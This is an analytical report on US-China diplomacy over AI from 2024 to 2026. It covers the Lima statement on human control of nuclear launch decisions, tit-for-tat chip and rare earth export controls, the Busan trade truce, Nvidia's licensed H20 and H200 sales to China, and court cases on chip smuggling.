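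Sullivan's visit to Beijing also came only ten weeks before the American election, so Beijing had little reason to start detailed work with officials who might soon leave office. After Donald Trump won, Sullivan urged the incoming team to take up the dialogue, but found it "far more laissez-faire" about AI and not particularly interested. The new team's attitude explains well the lack of progress in 2025, but not in the summer of 2024.

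No public evidence shows that either government proposed a date and was refused, or cancelled one over a dispute. Most likely, Beijing was in no hurry, Washington had nothing to offer on the subject Beijing cared about most, and the Biden administration ran out of time. But most of the testimony comes from American officials, who have some reason to blame Beijing and their successors.

### What Biden and Xi agreed in Lima

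Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on 16 November 2024 in Lima, Peru, eleven days after the US election. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Beijing's English account, reproduced in the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Xi meets Biden in Lima* (2024), contains the same phrase but introduces it with "stressed" instead of the American "affirmed". Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before.

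The commitment is that one sentence. The presidents signed no joint document, and each government published the sentence in its own readout. Neither version mentions AI. The link to AI comes from the sentence's position, right after remarks about the AI dialogue and the UN resolutions on AI that the two countries had backed. In the Chinese text by Han and Yang, two Xinhua reporters, the commitment is the last clause of a long sentence about AI governance.

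The Lima commitment covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but does not mention the systems that inform it. An AI warning system could mistake a satellite launch for an attack, and another program could rank the possible responses. If an officer then told the president that eight minutes remained to choose, and the president ordered a strike, the order would comply with the commitment because a human made the decision. The Pentagon had already gone further in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, where it promised to keep a human involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear weapons.

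Many of the dangers that worry specialists come from these supporting systems. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) lists faster engagements, which leave people less time to decide, and automatic target detection. If AI can find hidden submarines and mobile launchers, a government may doubt that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to retaliate. In a crisis, it might then fire early, even with a human in control throughout.

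The sentence that appears in both readouts also does not cover conventional weapons. The American readout adds that the leaders stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", but the Chinese readout has no such line. The American line is advice about attitude and does not rule out any drone, missile or targeting program. A statement on humans in military decisions came only in 2026.

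The two governments did not define human control or create a way to check that the other side was maintaining it. Checking would be hard. Sullivan points out that algorithms are harder to count than missiles, and that finding out everything an algorithm can do is harder still. Software that recommends a launch to an officer might need only a small change to order one.

### How the sentence was negotiated

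Sullivan says the nuclear weapons statement took more than a year to negotiate, so the work began around the time of the Woodside summit or earlier. He says it took so long because Chinese officials distrust American proposals to reduce risk. He also points out that Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so agreeing to it with Washington would show that Beijing differed from Moscow.

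The public record for 2024 fits this account. In the spring, the State Department pressed China and Russia to match American declarations on human control. In the summer, Chhabra said that every country should sign up to the principle. In September, China declined to sign a text on military AI at a summit in Seoul. Yet experts told GZERO Media, in *China's nuclear noncommitment*, that China had already indicated at the United Nations that powerful weapons should stay under human control. Beijing's policy on nuclear launches therefore probably did not change that autumn, but it became willing to state the policy jointly with the United States.

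Reporters in Lima asked Sullivan whether China had changed its position. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today," he replied, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). If the Geneva delegations did not discuss nuclear decisions, the nuclear weapons statement probably came out of the regular contacts between Sullivan and Wang Yi, who dealt with the whole relationship, including Taiwan and export controls. In that case, the separate AI channel contributed little to the main AI agreement of the Biden years.

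Sullivan said there was no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI, but he described a danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. MacCarthy and Schonander thought the statement mattered less. In their view, each country would have kept humans in control whatever the other did, and the two governments negotiated only when and where to say so. *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, says the statement eased concern that the major powers might automate launch decisions, but was perhaps more important as proof that they could agree.

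MacCarthy and Schonander are probably right that the nuclear sentence changed almost nothing inside the two militaries. But making the statement jointly hurt Beijing politically, at least with Moscow, which may explain why it took a year to negotiate. Beijing eventually agreed without getting any visible concession on chips. Xi raised the chip controls at the same meeting, saying that "small yard, high fences" was no way for a major country to behave, and Biden defended them. Both governments still included the nuclear sentence in their readouts.

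### The arms control talks that China suspended over Taiwan

American and Chinese officials held consultations on nuclear arms control on 6 November 2023, nine days before the Woodside summit, but did not hold another round under Biden. On 17 July 2024 the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said that Beijing had decided to "hold off" on a new round because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan. Lin added that China would talk if Washington respected China's "core interests" and created the necessary conditions.

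China openly linked nuclear talks to US arms sales to Taiwan. Liang (2024), in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, lists four arms packages that Washington had approved since the November round, worth about $1 billion in total. Two of them, approved in June 2024, comprised $300 million of spare parts for F-16 fighters and $360 million of drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. Congress had also set aside $2 billion in April to finance arms for Taiwan. The State Department replied that China's decision undermined strategic stability and raised the risk of an arms race.

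There is reason to doubt that the June arms sales were the real cause, because China's silence had begun in the winter. Lin was responding to press reports in which American officials had already said that China had turned down a follow-up meeting, according to *Arms control consultations with US halted* (Wang, 2024). In January, a White House official had publicly urged Beijing to respond to American ideas on reducing risk, according to the Inquirer's *China says halted nuclear arms talks with US*.

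Beijing also had a motive unrelated to Taiwan. Its arsenal was far smaller than America's and growing quickly, so it had little to gain from talks that might lead to limits. RSIS cites estimates of about 500 Chinese warheads in early 2024, up from 350 in 2021, against 3,708 in the American stockpile. American officials accused Beijing of following Russia's lead in refusing to talk, according to DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024). It is unclear whether Taiwan was the cause or a pretext.

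Beijing did not apply its Taiwan condition to AI, even on the question of nuclear weapons. Six weeks after Lin's announcement, Wang Yi agreed with Sullivan on a second AI round, and four months after it, Xi agreed to the Lima sentence. Washington had not given way in the meantime, and in October it approved another $2 billion of weapons for Taiwan, including air defence missiles.

The difference may lie in what each subject required of China. In Lima, Sullivan distinguished arms control, which concerns how many weapons a country has and where it puts them, from risk reduction, which concerns avoiding mistakes. Arms control talks would have led to questions about China's new missile silos. The Lima sentence required no numbers, inspectors or further meetings, so it is a weak test of separation because China had little to withhold. The sequence also doesn't rule out that Taiwan affected the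 AI talks. Wang Yi agreed to a second round, but nobody ever set a date for it, and neither government has said that arms sales were part of the reason.

### Chip controls and a mineral ban after Lima

The chip controls of 2 December 2024 came sixteen days after the Lima meeting. Besides the high-speed memory and the Entity List additions, they covered 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also gave itself authority over some chipmaking machines that foreign companies build abroad. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) lists slowing China's development of advanced AI that could change warfare as one of two main aims. It also quotes Sullivan in support, who had presented the Lima statement to the press as a step towards working with China on AI safety.

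MOFCOM responded the next day with the mineral ban. The same notice covered superhard materials and barred all exports of goods with military uses to American military users. *MOFCOM Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, shows that the ministry cited national security and non-proliferation, much as BIS does. According to Global Trade Alert's *China*, a record of trade measures, the ban stayed in force until 9 November 2025.

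Beijing had plenty of warning, which makes it hard to call this a betrayal of Lima. The South China Morning Post's *China-US talks in Bangkok yield 'useful' discussions on Taiwan, other issues* reports that Sullivan, after meeting Wang Yi in January 2024, said publicly that more export restrictions were coming and hinted that they would come in the autumn. Xi therefore accepted the nuclear sentence knowing that Washington would probably tighten the controls soon. Lima was the time to demand a pause in return, and neither government's account records such a demand.

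Beijing also responded to the December chip controls by restricting exports of materials, some of which are used in chips, and it did not disown the Lima sentence. In July, by contrast, it had responded to arms sales by stopping talks on a different subject. The December response is some evidence that Chinese leaders treated technology restrictions as a dispute to answer with trade measures, which matches their conduct in the Commerce and Treasury groups.

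The nuclear statement's survival is not evidence that a working AI channel would have survived. Beijing had no AI meeting to cancel in December 2024, since the second round had no date and the Biden administration had seven weeks left. It could have renounced the statement, but that would have suggested China might let a machine launch its missiles.

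## The 2025 trade war and the Busan truce

Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025 and by early March had added 20 percentage points to the tariffs on Chinese goods, citing China's part in the fentanyl trade. On 2 April he announced a further 34% as part of his "reciprocal" tariffs on most of the world. Beijing matched the increase, Trump raised his rate again, and within ten days the additional tariffs had reached 145% on Chinese goods and 125% on American ones. Analysts considered those rates close to a total embargo, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima.

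Beijing also restricted mineral exports. MOFCOM's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025), dated 4 April, required licences to export seven "medium and heavy" rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which keep magnets strong in hot motors. The timing suggested a reply to the tariffs, but the rule was written as an ordinary security control that applied to buyers in every country.

### The Geneva pause and the quarrel over chips

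He Lifeng met Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, in Geneva on 10 and 11 May. Each side's general tariff then stood at 125%, the original 34% plus 91 points of later retaliation. They agreed to cancel the 91 points, suspend 24 of the remaining 34 for 90 days and keep the other 10, according to China Daily's *China, US announce measures to ease tariff tensions*. That left tariffs of 10% on American goods and 30% on Chinese goods, which were higher because Trump kept his fentanyl tariffs.

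In the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025), China also promised to suspend or remove the "non-tariff countermeasures" it had taken against the United States since 2 April. The Americans expected this to lift the restrictions on rare earth exports, since the licensing rule dated from 4 April. But the rule was a security control that applied worldwide, so on its face it was not a countermeasure, and MOFCOM went on requiring licences. The statement does not mention rare earths, chips or export controls, so each government could believe that it was complying and the other was not.

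The statement also named only Bessent and Greer as the American negotiators, leaving out the Commerce Department, whose actions caused the first quarrel a day later. On 13 May the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) withdrew a Biden-era rule that had sorted most of the world's countries into tiers for AI chip exports, and published new guidance on Chinese chips. The first version of its press release stated that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world violated American export controls, which, read literally, applied even to Chinese companies using them in China. The reasoning was that Huawei had probably used American technology to make the chips without a licence, and American rules forbid dealing in goods made or exported illegally.

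Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) notes that BIS had replaced the release by 16 May. The softer replacement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), only alerts companies to "the risks of using" such chips. MOFCOM still accused Washington of undermining the Geneva consensus.

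Rare earth licences stayed scarce, and in late May BIS retaliated by telling Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens that they now needed a licence to sell chip design software to China. The three companies dominate the market for this software, which engineers need to lay out the billions of transistors on a modern chip. Fortune (2025) reported that American officials were accusing Beijing of violating the pact. The negotiators met again in London on 9 June.

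### The London framework

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick joined the American team in London, so the Chinese delegation could discuss rare earths with the head of the department that had restricted the software. Both governments described the outline of their agreement, but neither published the text. China would approve rare earth licences for civilian buyers, and the United States would withdraw a series of restrictions. Lutnick told reporters that Washington had imposed some of its measures because the rare earths were not arriving, and would lift those measures as the rare earths arrived.

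BIS dropped the software requirement in early July. Shipments of rare earth magnets from China to the United States had already risen from 46 tons in May to 353 tons in June, according to Leonard, Wingrove and Dlouhy, in *Trump extends China truce for 90 days, averting tariff hike*. (The administration also decided in July to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again, and Lutnick tied that decision to the magnets as well.)

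The Biden administration had taken one police institute off the Entity List in 2023 as part of an understanding on fentanyl. The London bargain was much larger because it covered a product that almost every Chinese chip designer uses, and Lutnick openly described it as an exchange. After a third round of talks in Stockholm, the two governments extended the tariff pause by another 90 days from 12 August (White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Stockholm* (2025)). Nicholas Lardy of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank in Washington, told Valentine (2025) that a final trade deal might include an easing of technology restrictions.

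### The rule on majority-owned affiliates

The negotiators met in Madrid in mid-September and made progress on the sale of TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. On 29 September, BIS issued the affiliates rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms.

Before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), its restrictions on a listed company covered the company's branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries, unless BIS listed those too. A listed firm could therefore set up a new company and order through it until BIS noticed. The 2025 rule adds up the shares of all listed owners, direct and indirect. If one listed firm owns 30% of a company and another owns 25%, the total is 55%, which is above the rule's 50% threshold, so exports to the company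 need a licence, as exports to its owners do.

This rule made much more work for exporters, who now had to trace a buyer's owners instead of just searching a list for the buyer's name. BIS could punish a forbidden sale even if the seller had not known about the ownership. A seller unsure how much of a buyer belonged to listed firms had to find out or apply for a licence before shipping.

The rule automatically covered Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars, because its Chinese parent, Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024. The Dutch government took control of Nexperia the day after the rule took effect. Beijing then blocked exports from the company's factories in China, and carmakers on several continents began to run short of chips that cost a few cents each.

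BIS said it changed the standard because it had determined, after consulting the departments of Defense, Energy, State and the Treasury, that the old one was "not sufficient to adequately protect U.S. national security". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said the bureau was "closing the loopholes" (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025)).

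### China's rare earth rules of October

China responded on 9 October with controls that went much further than its April licensing. MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) required foreign companies to get Chinese permission for some sales between two foreign countries. A Japanese factory that put one dollar's worth of Chinese dysprosium into a $1,000 motor would have needed a licence from Beijing to ship the motor to Germany, because the dysprosium met the threshold of 0.1% of the motor's value. The rule also covered magnets and related materials that foreign factories made from Chinese rare earths with certain refining or magnet-making technologies, whatever share of the value they made up.

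The whole scheme followed American models, as the law firm Jones Day (2025) pointed out. Washington claims authority over foreign goods that contain enough American content or are made with American technology. Ten days before MOFCOM's notice, it had extended its controls to companies half owned by listed firms. The notice had a version of each rule. MOFCOM would, in principle, refuse licences for foreign military users and for listed companies and their majority-owned subsidiaries. It would review case by case applications for materials used to make advanced chips and for research on AI "with potential military uses", so each government now had an export rule that addressed the other's possible military use of AI.

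On the same day, MOFCOM restricted some lithium-ion batteries and graphite parts and put 14 foreign organisations on its own blacklist, according to the law firm Fredrikson (2025). One was TechInsights, a Canadian firm known for taking Huawei's chips apart. Trump responded on 10 October by threatening an additional 100% tariff from 1 November and export controls on "any and all critical software".

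MOFCOM called this a "double standard". It pointed out that the American control list has more than 3,000 items against about 900 on China's, and that the US threshold for American content in foreign goods is sometimes zero. It also blamed Washington for starting the round, because the affiliates rule had hit thousands of Chinese companies within 20 days of the Madrid talks. The rule does help explain when Beijing acted, but China had probably been preparing its controls for longer than the ten days between the two, since they involved a licensing system with worldwide reach, its own compliance forms and cabinet approval.

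The two governments disagreed about whether Beijing had given any warning. MOFCOM said it had notified Washington through a "bilateral export control dialogue mechanism", while Greer told Fox News that "we were not notified" (Pekingnology's *Beijing, Washington had talks on trade "at the working level"*). MOFCOM did not identify the mechanism, though the description fits the information exchange that Raimondo had set up in 2023. If MOFCOM did send a message that way, it apparently never reached the people running the trade talks. Those talks continued, and working-level teams met on 13 October, three days after Trump's threat.

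### What each side suspended

He Lifeng, Bessent and Greer settled most of the terms in Kuala Lumpur in late October, and Trump and Xi approved them in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The two sides issued no joint text, so the table combines the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) with MOFCOM's account.

| Subject | United States | China | Original term |
|---|---|---|---|
| General tariffs | Keeps 10%, suspends 24 points | Keeps 10%, suspends 24 points | To 10 November 2026 |
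| Fentanyl | Cuts its tariff from 20% to 10% | Restricts precursor chemicals and suspends retaliatory tariffs on farm goods | None given |
| Export controls | Suspends the affiliates rule | Suspends the 9 October controls | One year |
| Shipping | Suspends port fees on Chinese vessels | Suspends its own port fees and related measures | One year |
| Minerals | No matching step | General licences for American users of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite (US account only) | None given |
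| Chip companies | No matching step | Ends investigations of American firms and lets Nexperia's Chinese plants export (US account only) | None given |
| Soybeans | No matching step | Buys 12 million tonnes by the end of 2025, then 25 million a year (US account only) | To the end of 2028 |

The American and Chinese accounts of the truce differ most on rare earths. The White House announced the "de facto removal" of the controls China had imposed since 2023, but China's commerce ministry promised only to suspend the October measures, and the April licensing of seven metals stayed in force. A general licence lets a supplier ship repeatedly to an approved customer without a new application each time. This helps magnet buyers, but the ministry still decides who gets a licence. China also suspended its December 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but kept the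 same notice's ban on sales to American military users.

The United States kept its 2022, 2023 and 2024 controls on chips and chipmaking, as well as the Entity List. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), the suspended affiliates rule would return on 10 November 2026 unless the government acted. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement*, advised companies to spend the year preparing for it.

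### The extension to January 2027

Bessent announced a two-month extension of the truce on 23 September 2026, after meeting He Lifeng and as Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit. Bessent said the two sides wanted to see if they could reach "a bigger deal", and that China was keeping its soybean promise but falling short on other farm goods (*US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026)). The governments also proposed reciprocal tariff cuts on about $60 billion of goods but had not finalised them by early November.

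*China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) reports that BIS extended the suspension of the affiliates rule to 10 January 2027, and that the US Trade Representative's office also extended 178 exemptions from older tariffs and the suspension of port fees. China extended its tariff suspension, its mineral waivers and the pause in its measures against 27 American companies. Global Trade Alert now lists 11 January 2027 as the start date of the October rare earth rule.

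By then American courts had ruled against the emergency-powers tariffs, including those Washington had agreed to suspend. According to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026), Beijing noted that Washington meant to replace them under another law, and China reserved the right to adjust its own tariffs in response. Suspending a tariff that the courts have struck down concedes little, so the truce now depends more on the export controls. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Ganglani that both sides had shifted their focus from tariffs to export controls.

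### Which controls Washington traded

Raimondo had insisted that the United States would explain its security controls but never negotiate over them. In 2025 the United States traded at least two such controls, besides the H20 decision. It withdrew the licence requirement for chip design software after the London talks and suspended the affiliates rule after the Kuala Lumpur talks. Both controls were new. BIS had imposed the software requirement during the dispute over the Geneva agreement, and the affiliates rule was exactly six weeks old when its suspension began.

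The justifications differed too. Lutnick treated the software restriction as leverage from the start, so trading it for magnets was consistent with that view. Suspending the affiliates rule is harder to explain, because BIS had just declared that national security required it. BIS gave no security reason in the suspension notice, saying only that it would "continue to evaluate" the matter. The White House presented the deal as a whole, rather than the rule's suspension, as a victory that safeguarded national security.

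BIS estimated that the suspension would save exporters 245 licence applications in a year. That number is small compared with the thousands of companies MOFCOM complained about, but it probably understates the effect, since few sellers apply when they expect a refusal.

A defender of the bargain could reply that rare earths are also a security matter, because American missiles and fighter jets need magnets made from them. An official weighing a loophole in the Entity List against a magnet shortage is comparing two risks to the same armed forces. This argument is serious, but accepting it means giving up the older American position that security controls are not negotiable, and it lets Beijing ask what the United States would want in return for lifting any other control.

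### Compromise or an invitation to more pressure

Two years of explanation in the Commerce talks of 2023 and 2024 did not persuade Beijing to lift any mineral controls, but a few weeks of bargaining in June 2025 increased magnet shipments almost eightfold. The Busan terms lasted their full year, and both governments renewed them. *US and China Reach Trade Concessions Following Trump-Xi Meeting* (Huld and Zhou, 2025) describes a move towards a more stable framework for managing economic relations. Song Guoyou of Fudan University in Shanghai told Ma that keeping these promises built confidence for the next round.

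The former officials and Democrats in Congress who objected to such trades can point to the order of events. China restricted rare earths in April and got the software licence requirements lifted by July. In October it tried a far wider restriction, and within weeks Washington had suspended the affiliates rule and halved the fentanyl tariff. In the exchange over export controls, China mostly gave up rules that had not yet taken effect.

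Beijing makes the same complaint about Washington. The Chinese experts whom Ma interviewed urged Washington to stop using new restrictions as bargaining leverage, and they could cite the controls on design software as an example. Both complaints are well founded. After the London talks, each government had reason to think it could impose new controls and later trade them for concessions, and the exchange in Kuala Lumpur confirmed this. But the critics have not shown how Washington could have restored its supply of magnets in time by refusing to bargain.

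### Official contact on AI risk in 2025

There is no public record of a government-to-government session on AI risk in 2025. The second round that Sullivan and Wang Yi had agreed to in August 2024 never took place, and the new administration talked about AI mainly as a race. The BIS release on Huawei's chips, for example, ended with a promise to "maintain global AI dominance".

Neither government listed AI safety among the results of the Kuala Lumpur or Busan meetings. According to Beijing's account of the leaders' meeting, Xi named AI as a field with good prospects for cooperation, along with combating money laundering and responding to infectious diseases, but the published terms included nothing on AI cooperation. The 2025 talks dealt with AI in terms of chips, software and the metals needed to make chips.

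There was no AI channel in 2025, so the year provides little evidence about whether one could have survived a trade war. But the events of that year did put Bessent in charge of the subject when it came back. In September 2026, he discussed a formal AI dialogue with the Chinese leadership on the same visit at which he extended the truce.

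## Nvidia's chip sales, model copying and the companies' part in the talks

Throughout 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met senior officials in Washington and Beijing to discuss AI chips. Nvidia wanted to sell its chips to China, and American AI laboratories wanted to stop Chinese rivals from copying their models.

### The H20 and the 15% share

Nvidia told investors that the licence requirement Washington imposed on the H20 in April 2025 was based on the chip's memory speed and its links to other chips, which TPP does not measure.

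Memory speed matters because a chip has to read through a whole model to produce each token (a word or part of one). A model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers it learned in training, fills about 70 gigabytes if each parameter takes one byte. The H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it can produce about 57 tokens a second for a single user. Nvidia's H200, which Washington barred from China at the time, reads 4,800 gigabytes a second and can produce about 69. The H200 has nearly seven times the computing power, which matters most in training, but the H20 was not much slower at answering one user's questions.

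Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and orders that it could no longer use. Huang met Trump at the White House on 10 July, and within a week Nvidia announced that Washington had promised licences. Lutnick tied that decision to rare earth magnets. In August Nvidia and its American competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from selling such chips in China. Trump said he had asked for 20%.

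Lawyers doubted that the arrangement was legal, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law of 2018 forbids fees for licence applications. Critics of the sales objected that a chip which threatens national security is no safer after the government has taken 15% of the revenue. Little money was at stake in the end. Nvidia's H20 sales were $4.6 billion in the quarter when the restriction began but only about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, 15% of which is about $7.5 million.

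### Why Beijing turned down chips it could have had

H20 sales stayed low mainly because Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, citing proposals in Congress to track the location of exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back door. In September officials reportedly told the largest companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip designed for China.

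In July, Lutnick said on television that Washington wanted to sell China enough chips for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Chinese leaders found the remark insulting, according to the Financial Times. It was also fairly close to the official argument for the sales, so Chinese regulators had reason to take it seriously.

In 2026, Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of Nvidia's H200 chips to train models, but should give priority to Chinese processors for inference, the work of running a finished model. The total might come to fewer than 200,000 H200s, according to a report in The Information cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). This division suits a government that wants its own chip industry to grow. Inference gives Chinese chipmakers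 a large market for weaker chips, while the laboratories still get some Nvidia hardware for training, which Chinese chips do badly.

### The H200 decision and the route through America

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, and AMD its MI325X, in return for a 25% fee to the government, according to the legal news service JD Supra. The BIS rule of January 2026 put this into effect by allowing licences for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, nearly seven times that of the chip Washington had restricted in April 2025.

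Because of the fee, H200s sold to China pass through the United States first. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but the rule relaxes only exports from the United States, and BIS still presumes it will refuse shipments to China from anywhere else. Nvidia therefore has to bring the chips to America, where the government collects its 25% as an import tariff, which the Constitution allows. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), notes that the tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the export rule. An independent American laboratory then tests samples from the shipment before it goes to China.

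The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also requires the exporter to certify that no military user will get the chips or rent time on them. If the buyer is a cloud company, the exporter has to list its intended remote customers from China, Russia and several other countries. The cloud company needs BIS's agreement before it gives an undisclosed customer the weights of a model trained on the chips (the parameters, which anyone could copy and run). Checking this inside a Chinese data centre would be difficult, and the rule relies largely on what the buyer tells the exporter. The rule is also stricter on a Chinese company's foreign offices than on its headquarters. BIS will consider an application to sell H200s to Alibaba in Hangzhou, but an application for Alibaba's Singapore office faces a presumption of denial.

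Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a bureau press release that selling the H200 under these conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had already said that China was "rejecting" the chip (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*).

### What Nvidia delivered

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but the first H200s did not reach China until the summer of 2026. In late August, Nvidia was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from the country (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). It then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter to 25 October, about 2% of its reported revenue of $115.8 billion. If the tariff applied to the full sale price, the US government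 collected around $600 million.

On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" US-approved AI chips to China. She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). BIS had issued its new rule on chip exports and remote access the day before, but Beijing's import limits could explain the halt just as well.

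Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because if all $2.4 billion had been for those chips, they would have cost only $4,000 each, a small fraction of the normal price. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the stockpile as licensed sales to China, or the estimate is much too high. One of Reuters' sources said that several big internet companies had each received about 10,000 of the chips, according to AsiaOne.

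In December 2026 the position for a buyer in mainland China is as follows.

| Nvidia chip | American rule | Supply |
|---|---|---|
| B300, from the newer Blackwell generation | Sale barred | Unofficial market only |
| H200 | Licence, reviewed case by case, with a 25% tariff on the way through the United States | Nvidia has stopped shipping; Beijing limits imports |
| RTX PRO 5500, a workstation card | Sale allowed | Orders far exceed production |

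The workstation card is built for powerful desktop computers, but ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million at about $11,400 each. Total Chinese orders passed six million. Nvidia indicated that it could make at most three million for the whole world in 2027 and might supply 5% to 10% of what customers wanted, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Tom's Hardware's later report, *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order*, put the share at 1%. Buyers who expect rationing often order more than they need, so actual demand was probably below six million.

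### Do sales keep China dependent?

Nvidia's case for selling chips to China depends on its software. Programmers have spent nearly two decades writing AI programs for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for its own chips, and a company that switches to Huawei's chips has to rewrite and retest much of that work. Nvidia argues that as long as Chinese developers can buy its chips, they will keep improving CUDA and Huawei will struggle to build a rival platform. It expects that developers who are cut off will instead make Huawei's platform good enough to sell abroad. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate that America is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology, but that Americans should get the best chips first and have more of them than anyone else. In April he had called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News'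 *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

Opponents of the sales reply that computing power is what China's laboratories lack most, so every chip sold to them helps them catch up. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, also described chips as a constraint in 2024, when he said that money had never been his company's problem but that bans on advanced chips were.

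The market figures fit the opponents' account of a shortage. In October 2026 a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier. Companies with enough Chinese chips would not pay that. Domestic production started from a low base. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 of its main model in 2026, but chips made in China still cannot match the H200 for training.

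The same figures also support part of Nvidia's case. After four years of controls, Chinese engineers still preferred Nvidia's products. Huang says the restrictions cut Nvidia's share of China's market for AI data-centre chips from a near monopoly to effectively nothing, and much of that business went to Chinese firms. Nvidia called the American rules "outdated" when news of the workstation orders came out (Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*).

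The weak point in the dependence argument is the assumption that Chinese engineers decide what Chinese companies buy. Beijing has shown it can admit some H200s for training, reserve inference for domestic chips and change the quota whenever Huawei's output rises. Such a policy gives China the chips it most needs without making it much more dependent, the opposite of what Lutnick intended.

Beijing's behaviour also weakens the opponents' case, because a government that considered computing power its most urgent problem would be unlikely to leave a large stock of H200s in Hong Kong. The most likely explanation is that the companies and the ministries want different things. ByteDance needs chips this year, while the planners will accept slower progress now in exchange for a supply that Washington cannot cut off. On the evidence so far, sales would relieve a real shortage but create dependence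 only to the extent that Beijing allowed it.

### Smuggling and the Senate hearing

Some Chinese buyers got the chips anyway, through smugglers. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its central figure. If the central figure is right, smugglers brought in about as many chips that year as the number of H200s that Beijing was reportedly ready to admit legally in 2026.

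Court cases give a better idea of the smugglers' methods. On the day Trump announced the H200 decision, the Justice Department revealed a case in Texas involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, which were then illegal to send to China without a licence. The smugglers had relabelled the goods with a fake company's name. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker, and two other people with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors said that company's purchases came to about $2.5 billion, and alleged that the defendants had set out dummy servers to deceive inspectors.

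For years Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, denied that the company's most advanced chips were being smuggled into China. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", his first public admission, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026)).

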